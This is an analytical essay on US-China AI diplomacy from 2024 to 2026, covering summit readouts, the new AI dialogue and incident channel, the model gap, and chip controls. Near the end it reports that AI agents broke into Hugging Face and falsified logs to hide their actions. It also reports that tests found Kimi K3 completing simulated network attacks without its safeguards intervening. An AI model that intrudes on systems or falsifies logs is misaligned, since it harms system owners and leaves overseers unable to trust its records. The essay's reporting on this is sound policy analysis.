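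Xi and Biden met for the last time in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing's account included the same principle. Neither government said who had proposed it. In May of that year, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would make such decisions, as the United States, Britain and France had done. Beijing thus accepted something Washington had openly requested. It could do so comfortably because the principle applied to both countries, required no inspection and did not make China admit that it had ever planned otherwise.

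### Who announced the AI dialogue

When the presidents next met, in Busan in October 2025, it was the Chinese who brought up AI in public. Fortune (2025), citing the Chinese account, reported that Xi listed AI among subjects on which the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House published a fact sheet about trade, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It called the deal a "massive victory" and did not mention cooperation on AI.

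The two governments' accounts also differed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had called AI a major focus of the summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question, said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had published its fact sheet two days earlier but still had not formally announced the dialogue.

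The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* treated Guo's statement as confirmation of what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said on television. Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would discuss guardrails (limits meant to keep AI safe), and added that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Trump had sounded much less committed when Fox News asked him about guardrails, saying they were possible but "a little hard" to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

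Guo described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers". A Chinese official could defend talks between equals far more easily than talks in which the leading country sets rules for the one behind. Washington also had reason to be cautious, because Trump had told Americans that the main thing was to win the AI race. In May 2026, Trump seemed less comfortable than the Chinese government discussing limits with the other country.

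Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after many developing countries had joined Beijing's AI partnerships. This reverses the usual accusation by presenting Washington as the government acting under pressure. The official accounts record only that the presidents agreed, which neither supports nor contradicts the Chinese claim.

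### The September texts

The talks took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, during trade negotiations between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's report, reproduced in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI only in one sentence at the end and did not say what the negotiators had discussed. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that they had talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

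Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue. Global Times reported that the ministry meant the first in the trade channel. The earlier Geneva talks were not part of that channel.

The same day, Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could "continue their dialogue" on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. He also said they should use their respective strengths instead of putting up barriers against each other, according to Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), citing the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The word "continue" was useful because carrying on existing talks does not look like a change of course.

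Late on 25 September the White House published the results of the summit. China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI one after the other, and they differ only in these details:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
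| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences are so alike that negotiators almost certainly agreed on a common text, which each government then adjusted. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first. Neither version states who suggested the dialogue or the channel, or what counts as an incident.

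The two accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry then continued to write "AI", avoiding Trump's term without contradicting him.

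The refusal to change the name could be an example of Beijing avoiding the appearance of following an American lead, since the change would have had no other drawback for it. But any careful drafter might have kept "AI" because it is the term in Chinese law and in UN documents, while researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

Chinese ministries also described the dialogue differently from one another. On 28 September Guo called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had presented it as part of the trade talks, but Guo did not. Each ministry may have been describing only its own part of the work, but the difference could matter later.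 If AI stays in the trade talks, Chinese negotiators can more easily ask for chips or lower tariffs in return for a safety commitment. In its statement, the White House did not say which channel the dialogue belongs to.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after Washington released the remote-access rule. In the full Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's own view, with no mention of a request from Trump or a formal agreement about it.

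Further down, the same readout reports Trump as wanting more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". The Chinese government was therefore willing to print "super intelligence" as long as the term was attributed to Trump. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a shorter account, leaves out that remark. Its warning about AI also refers to "safety risks", where the embassy's text has "security risks". Both words are probably translations of *anquan*, which can mean either, so inferring a policy from the English word would be a mistake.

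The White House had not released its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported on the summit. The American account consists of what Trump and Bessent said to journalists, and it became more definite within a day:

1. On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed they both had "a strong interest" in the subject. He said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that they had not got into the definition.
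2. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
3. The same day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) turned the first of these statements into a headline about an agreement, but Trump had said only that he and Xi agreed on their interest in the subject and that guardrails were a good idea. His stronger statement the next day was about something the two governments would do later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would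 negotiate them. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in either of the Chinese accounts. The presidents probably liked the idea in principle and left everything else to their officials.

Bessent's version is harder to assess. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed it beside Xinhua's report of Xi's words, and the two clearly overlap. But Xi spoke of all AI without saying what human control would require, whereas Bessent described a rule for military operations that would go well beyond the nuclear principle of 2024. China has been willing to restrict little in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so it would be surprising if Xi had accepted such a rule in an hour-long meeting. Perhaps he agreed with a general remark of Trump's and Bessent reported it as a commitment. He may also have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and Beijing may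 have preferred not to publicise a promise that affects its armed forces.

The American statements also had a domestic audience. Trump had just lost both chambers of Congress. KJZZ linked his new interest in guardrails to a series of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace his cyber director. But the same day he told NBC that guardrails were good, he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to "control and suppress" the technology. He may have wanted to reassure people who feared AI without alarming those who thought regulation would help China.

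Chinese state media reported Trump's remarks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) said that Trump had told reporters the two countries "could" work together on safeguards, which is weaker than his claim that they had agreed to. It also repeated his statement that America was first in AI and China second. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Chinese critics had said much the same about Amodei's essay, but Cui said it calmly, in an article about improving relations.

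### Did the November exchange take place?

No public report seems to show that the exchange of testing practice took place. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as something he expected, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Two other meetings in November could easily be mistaken for the exchange promised in September. On 12 November the Communist Party's International Department hosted the "US-China Political Dialogue" in Beijing, where representatives of American political parties and business discussed the general state of relations (News, *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump*, 2026). The next day officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The presidents talked about AI on 19 November. Either government could count that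 conversation as the promised exchange, but neither has publicly done so.

Officials may have met without announcing it, as Xinhua had published only one sentence on the September talks. The chip rule may instead have delayed the meeting, or officials may have been too busy with the leaders' summit. The next reports on the dialogue should make this clearer, particularly if officials refer to a second or third round.

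### When the accounts mention technology restrictions

The American and Chinese accounts treat trade and technology restrictions very differently from one meeting to the next:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No complaint about export controls | Objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Defence of limits on advanced technology | Criticism of "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for such limits |
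| Busan, October 2025 | Chinese controls on rare earths, and a suspended American rule on listed firms' affiliates | Matching suspensions by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Concerns about rare earth supplies | No mention of rare earths in the main readout |
| Washington, September 2026 | None in the passage on AI | None in the passage on AI, though Xi spoke against "mutual barriers" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chip limits defended in interviews and at a press conference | None |

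Beijing complained most directly about AI restrictions in 2024 and said least in November 2026, days after the remote-access rule. The state of relations therefore explains how prominently the controls appear in Chinese readouts better than the severity of the controls does. Xi wanted a warm summit in Shenzhen, and in the Chinese readout he only asked both sides to manage their unresolved differences and prevent escalation. The Straits Times interpreted this as a veiled reference to the chip rule.

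Beijing left the rule out of its readout, but its Commerce and Foreign ministries had attacked it in public two days before the summit. Beijing could object to the rule through spokesmen while Xi talked about friendship, so that he didn't look as if he had asked for relief and failed to get it. Trump and Bessent had less reason to avoid the subject, since limits on chip sales to China are popular in Congress. Trump told reporters he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

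### Habit, disagreement or fear of looking weak

Most of these differences are to be expected between any two governments, since each reports its own leader at length and shortens what the other leader said. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the May readouts and found that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine about how the two countries should treat each other. The White House left out Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue in the relationship, and Beijing was more cautious about Iran. Because the accounts also differ on aircraft orders and the Middle East, a difference on AI is weak evidence that Beijing is especially sensitive about technology.

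A disagreement is more likely to be real if it lasts through a change of government. In Geneva, when Biden was president, Beijing asked for the UN to have a central role, and Guo repeated the request in September 2026, under Trump. Neither administration endorsed it. Beijing has objected to restrictions on Chinese technology for just as long, though it now leaves the objection out of some readouts.

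American officials tend to describe Chinese commitments as firmer or more complete than the Chinese do, a difference that bears on whether Beijing appears to yield. The White House said after Busan that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, although Beijing kept those of April 2025. In May 2026 the White House announced Chinese farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, while China's Commerce Ministry called the trade results preliminary. In September the American text already referred to the dialogue as "established", and in November Bessent described Xi's general appeal for human control as a rule for military operations. American and Chinese accounts of China's 1991 missile commitment had differed in the same way.

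This pattern suits both governments, because an American president can claim he obtained something while Chinese leaders can say they promised little or acted on their own initiative. The pattern fits the idea that Beijing avoids appearing to yield, but it would also arise if American officials exaggerated or Chinese officials wanted room to change their minds later.

The texts compared here are also mostly in English, and the Chinese government publishes English versions largely for foreigners. People in China could have read something different, as they did after the 2001 spy plane collision. A better test of Beijing's concern about its home audience would compare the Chinese and English versions of each readout and examine which comments censors allowed on Weibo. Chinese-language coverage of Trump's claim that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" would be especially useful evidence.

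None of these meetings produced a public Chinese commitment that would slow its AI developers or open their laboratories to foreigners, so the readouts cannot show how Beijing would describe such a commitment. They do show that Beijing is comfortable saying publicly that it talks to Washington about AI, since it announced the dialogue in May before the White House did. The vague wording that makes such talks easy could also lead to disputes. If American officials believe that Xi promised human involvement in all major military operations, and Chinese officers believe he only endorsed a principle, each government could eventually accuse the other of misrepresenting what happened in Shenzhen.

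## Does progress in Chinese AI make safety concessions easier or harder?

When Chinese officials first discussed AI with the Americans, in Geneva in May 2024, few people outside the industry could have named a Chinese AI model. By the summer of 2026 Chinese companies had built seven of the ten models that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. It is unclear whether this success makes Beijing more or less willing to accept limits on AI.

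One argument is that progress makes concessions easier. A country that is nearly level with the United States can accept a joint limit without looking weak, since nobody would compare its position to ZTE's when the company's factories stopped. It also has more reason to worry about accidents, because its own models are now good enough to cause them.

The opposing argument is that progress makes concessions harder. China's models improved while Washington was restricting its chips, so officials may conclude that defiance works and they need not give anything up. A country about to catch up also has the most to lose from a pause. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought China's belief that it can catch up complicates talks on cooperation, though the talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, Beijing's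 decisions depend on its leaders' expectations, which may differ from the test results.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most researchers measure the gap in months, by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by this measure Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The margins of error are wide enough to change that figure by several months.

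The main estimates are these:

- December 2025. Chinese models' average lag of seven months since 2023 hid a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.
- May 2026. The best open models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, Epoch AI found. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this estimate covers open models from every country.
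- May 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspected a political agenda and pointed to an independent index on which the gap was steady.
- July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.
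- September 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put open models 4.4 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its own technology chief had called the report partly advocacy.
- November 2026. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

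Other estimates use percentages, which make the gap look much smaller. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 9% in May (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When both models already answer most questions correctly, a two-point difference can represent months of work. Percentages from different tests also can't be combined to show a trend. Stanford University's annual AI report put the gap at 2.7% in April (Caixin Global, 2026), a month before Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9%.

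The newest reports suggest that the gap between Chinese and American models may be growing again. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). By 27 November, the best American model on that index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months but did not say who had estimated this. The index had also recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the 18-point gap is not all due to American progress.

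Together, these figures put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind during 2026, with no clear trend. A Chinese official could sincerely believe that China is about to catch up, and the state press encourages that belief. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented the 3% figure as the lowest on record.

### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. When the model got an answer right, the training strengthened the kind of reasoning that had led to it. After many rounds, the model learned to check its own work and try another approach when it was stuck. OpenAI had released a similar model four months earlier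 but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published both a description of its method and the model itself, so other developers could copy them.

R1 also took little computing to train, about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month later, took nearly 90 times as many and scored about the same, but it used an unusually large amount of computing for its ability. That August, OpenAI released an open model that matched R1's score with about the same amount of computing as R1, so Chinese developers were not alone in this efficiency for long.

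R1 is weaker evidence that China can defy American chip controls than Chinese commentators claimed. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls and could sell to China legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese engineers got remarkable results from American hardware, but R1 did not show that they could do without it.

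The success extended beyond one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Beijing would have to make all the Chinese developers comply with any agreement.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, but in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler was defending his own agency's controls, and Huawei has expanded production since. But in December 2025 McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

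Each Huawei chip is also less powerful. Tom's Hardware compared the specifications of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with those of Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Nvidia chip performs about 18 to 25 times as many operations per second at the low precision developers often use to run models. It also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei can link many weaker chips together, but it would have to manufacture far more of them to match the same computing power.

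China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the extra power doesn't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory, which is what holds Chinese developers back.

### The danger from China's own models

British and American testers have produced some of the best evidence that Chinese progress creates risks for China. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

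On a harder test with 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of this. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, including criminals in China, and many Chinese companies have weakly defended networks. American export controls do not protect those companies. This supports the argument that progress gives Beijing its own reasons to want safety rules, at least for hacking. But Beijing would not necessarily want those rules in an agreement with Washington, since it could, on its own, order Moonshot to fix the model's safeguards or restrict the release of open models.

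### Safety rules before and after R1

Beijing was regulating AI well before DeepSeek made Chinese models famous. Its main measures before R1 were these:

- August 2023. Interim rules on generative AI took effect. Companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public had to assess their security and register them if they could influence public opinion. The rules exempted models that a company had not released to the public.
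- February 2024. A standards committee explained how to carry out the assessment. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was supposed to refuse. Many of the risks on the committee's list were political, such as content that undermines socialist values.
- September 2024. The same committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentioned that people might one day lose control of AI.
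- December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. He said a driver could not press the accelerator with confidence without working brakes. Few people in Beijing could have grasped R1's significance by then, so the speech is best treated as a pre-R1 statement.

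Official interest in AI risk continued afterwards. In February 2025, a network of Chinese research institutions presented itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. In April, Xi told the Politburo to prepare for AI emergencies. In September, new rules required labels on AI-generated content, and a second version of the framework gave more attention to loss of control and to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026, called for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

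This record fits neither argument well. China adopted some of these measures before it neared parity, which suggests it didn't need near-parity to take safety seriously. Its leaders also stayed interested in safety after R1, as they should not have if R1 had persuaded them that only speed mattered. Most of the rules would look much the same if R1 had never appeared. The rules are also domestic, and nearly all of them govern what AI products may output or do, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit on how powerful its models may become.

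### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips changed more clearly. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, for the Chinese market. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip, hoping Chinese developers would become "addicted to the American technology stack".

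On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip contained a hidden way to control it remotely, which Nvidia denied. In August officials reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Some officials reportedly found Lutnick's remark insulting.

Beijing went further that November, requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and ordering projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. It decided case by case on projects that were further along. The rule guaranteed Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers a market.

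In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. Chinese officials again hesitated. According to press reports in January 2026, customs officers had orders not to let the chip in, and the government told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Beijing reportedly let some large companies import H200s, with conditions.

These decisions support the argument that progress encourages defiance. Washington offered China chips that Chinese developers badly wanted, and Beijing rejected many of them. A government with no alternatives could hardly have done this. Jin Canrong, the Renmin University scholar whom Duchâtel and colleagues cite, also named China's industrial strength as a reason for Beijing's firmer line, though it was only one of three.

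The decisions also weaken the claim that Beijing will never slow its AI developers down. Refusing H20s left those companies with less compute than they could have had. Chinese leaders accepted this because it served self-reliance and was their own choice. However, the refusal limited developers less than it appears to have, since private companies could still rent better chips abroad and Beijing seems to have relented on the H200 when its largest companies needed it.

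### What changed at the same time

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, so comparing Chinese behaviour before and after R1 also means comparing Biden's presidency with Trump's second term. Beijing might have discouraged purchases of the H20 because R1 had made it confident, because Lutnick had insulted it, or because its rare earth controls had just forced Washington to compromise, and all three events fell within seven months.

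The record on talks is no easier to interpret. The two governments held no publicly announced official AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026. The gap began eight months before R1 was released, during an American election year. It ended after a trade truce and two summits, and two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The accidents may have persuaded Beijing that the danger was real, or the truce may have made it politically safe to resume talks with the Americans. The quality of Chinese models probably mattered less than either, since their position relative to American models was not consistently better in September 2026 than a year earlier.

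R1 did not lead Beijing to abandon domestic safety rules or refuse to discuss AI with Washington, and near-parity with the United States did not lead it to offer any limit on its most capable models. This sequence rules out some strong claims about whether Chinese progress makes safety concessions easier or harder, but it fits almost any more moderate view.

### If the gap closes or widens

The two arguments would be easier to tell apart if the gap changed a lot. They predict roughly the following:

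| What happens | If progress makes concessions easier | If progress makes concessions harder |
|---|---|---|
| China gets closer but is still behind | Beijing offers more and may propose joint limits | Beijing resists a pause more strongly |
| China draws level | Beijing is more willing still | A pause loses its main disadvantage for Beijing |
| The gap widens, but leaders expect to close it | Beijing avoids agreements that might look like weakness | Beijing still refuses a pause, for fear of making the gap permanent |
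| The gap widens and leaders lose hope | Beijing is more defensive still | A pause becomes more attractive because it stops the gap from growing |

On the second argument, resistance to a pause should peak just before China catches up and then fall. China followed a similar course with nuclear weapons, testing until it was ready to sign the test ban. A pause could therefore be hardest to negotiate in the months before China catches up and easiest in the months after. But this assumes that leaders care mainly about how good their models are. If they care about how many AI systems China can run, the chip shortage would keep them wary of a pause long after its models had caught up.

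Chinese progress also affects what Washington will offer. On a trip to Washington, Qian found that people wanted a larger American lead before they would feel comfortable slowing down, but none of them could say how large. She argues that anxiety about China keeps growing even when tests show China is behind. If every good Chinese model frightens the American government, it will probably respond with more export controls, and that pressure would make a joint limit harder for Beijing to accept. Chinese progress could therefore make an agreement less likely even if it made Beijing more confident.

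The remote-access rule of November 2026 may soon widen the gap. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it can no longer rent enough advanced chips. But if Beijing becomes less cooperative in 2027, the reason could be either its weaker position or its anger at the rule. A change that Washington did not cause, such as another Chinese advance in training methods, would be a better test.

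## Which AI safety commitments would cost Beijing most at home

The AI safety commitment that would do Beijing the most political harm at home is probably a ceiling on compute while Washington still restricted China's access to chips. Other ambitious commitments would also do harm. On 10 November 2026, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what Washington wanted from the new AI dialogue at a National Committee on US-China Relations gala in New York. Judging by how Beijing has handled earlier American requests, nothing on his list would do it much political harm at home.

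### Bessent's agenda and the ambassador's remarks

The Treasury released the speech as prepared for delivery. Bessent named three aims for the dialogue, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026):

- to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before companies release them;
- to exchange best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology;
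- to set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models.

The two governments had already agreed on the channel. Bessent said only that he expected the exchanges to happen. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

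Most of this would be easy for a Chinese official to defend, because every item applies to both countries. Bessent even quoted Samuel Shaw, the first American consul in China, on commerce that was "in all cases equal". But he also said the dialogue had begun at President Trump's direction. In May he had been less tactful, saying the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

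Xie's speech was friendly and general. According to the Chinese news report *美中关系全国委员会举行成立60周年 共话中美未来* (2026), he said relations had had some setbacks, but both countries still gained from cooperation and their peoples still wanted friendship.

He had been more specific about AI earlier in the year. In May he told *Newsweek* that the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI or attempts at technological enclosure, according to Xinhua's *Interactions between heads of state provide irreplaceable strategic guidance for China-U.S. relations*. In June he told American business leaders that AI could not be left to grow wild, and that the two countries should make good use of their official dialogue, the technology news site TMTPost reported.

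In January, Xie said there was "no room for compromise at all" on major issues of sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China sincere in developing China-U.S. relations while upholding principles* (2026). Admitting foreign inspectors would involve sovereignty, reporting compute would involve security, and limiting AI capabilities would involve development. Bessent's three items do not obviously involve any of these, although "development interests" is vague enough to cover almost anything Beijing wants to refuse.

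### Rating the commitments

Five questions help to predict how much a commitment would hurt Beijing at home:

1. Is it reciprocal? A duty that Washington also accepts looks much less like an unequal treaty.
2. Would people in China notice it? An inconspicuous commitment needs little defence.
3. Does it slow Chinese AI development? If so, it conflicts with self-reliance and with the government's targets for the industry.
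4. Does it let foreigners into Chinese facilities?
5. Who would seem to have proposed it? Quek and Johnston's experiment suggests that a concession looks worse if it follows an American threat.

The ratings below are the author's inference from Beijing's past behaviour and the survey experiments. None of those surveys asked about these commitments.

| Commitment | Reciprocal? | Visible in China? | Slows development? | Foreigners in facilities? | Apparent proposer | Likely cost at home |
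|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Both countries | Very low |
| Exchange of testing practice | Yes | Barely | Hardly | No | Both countries | Low |
| Human control of weapons | Yes | If Beijing publicises it | Perhaps some military systems | No | Both presidents | Low with the public, higher in the armed forces |
| Incident channel | Yes | The agreement is; warnings only if they leak | No | No | Washington | Low until a serious Chinese accident |
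| Disclosure of models or compute | Possibly | Somewhat | Not directly | No | Washington | Medium |
| Common ceiling on model capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, once China reached it | Probably, to check compliance | American AI companies | High |
| Inspection by an international body | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Perhaps the UN | High |
| Inspection by American officials | Possibly | Very | Slightly | Yes | Washington | Very high |
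| Compute ceiling while chip controls remain | On paper | Yes | Yes | Probably, to check compliance | Washington | Highest |

Whether Washington proposed a commitment seems to matter less than what it would require. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Bessent*, a reposted Associated Press report. The presidents agreed to create one that same week, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. So Beijing does not automatically refuse proposals known to come from Washington. Xinhua had said so little about the talks that most Chinese readers had no reason to think of the channel as an American idea.

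Beijing has far more trouble disguising a slowdown in AI development or a foreign inspector than a proposal, which Chinese editors can credit to Xi. Engineers will notice if their company cancels its next model.

Even an exchange of testing practice could become embarrassing for Beijing. American government testers have already published an estimate of how far DeepSeek's model trails American ones. If the exchange helped them publish more such comparisons, Chinese readers might come to see it as a test set by Washington. The two governments could avoid this by exchanging only methods and letting each country decide whether to publish its own results.

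Disclosure of compute is the commitment with the largest gap between political damage at home and strategic damage. A confidential table showing how many chips each company runs would anger few members of the public, but it would anger Chinese officials because BIS could use it to design its next export control. Beijing might therefore flatly refuse disclosure even if the public never heard of the proposal.

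A compute ceiling would be harder for Beijing to defend at home than American inspectors, even though inspectors would be more visible. Beijing has accepted inspectors before, at ZTE and in chemical plants, but it has never agreed to stay below a limit while the other country worked to stop it from reaching that limit. A ceiling would also need some form of checking, so Beijing might have to defend a ceiling and inspectors at once.

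### How the incident channel would work

The channel with Washington depends first on Chinese companies telling their own government what has gone wrong, as Paul Triolo pointed out to VOA. Requiring them to report is probably the easiest step for Beijing to defend, because a regulator could announce it as an ordinary domestic rule before any message went to Washington. The State Security minister, Chen Yixin, has already called for better monitoring and early warning, so officials could present the rule as a response to his call.

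Next, the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, which is harder. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent breaking into websites, is a much lower threshold than the serious physical or economic harm that Kyle Chan of Brookings had in mind. In the July attack on Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. That attack would plainly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

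The lower threshold might suit Beijing better at first. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American models, so Washington would have sent the embarrassing messages, and Chinese media could have presented the channel as a way to make Americans admit their accidents. Beijing would lose this advantage as Chinese companies ran more agents of their own. With the higher threshold, Beijing would have less to admit, but each admission would concern something serious that the public might well hear about anyway.

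If agents can hide what they have done by falsifying logs, a company may discover an incident weeks late, and the other government may suspect that the delay was deliberate. Beijing would then be accused of covering up an incident it had not known about. A rule that counted the deadline from discovery rather than from the incident would give it some protection.

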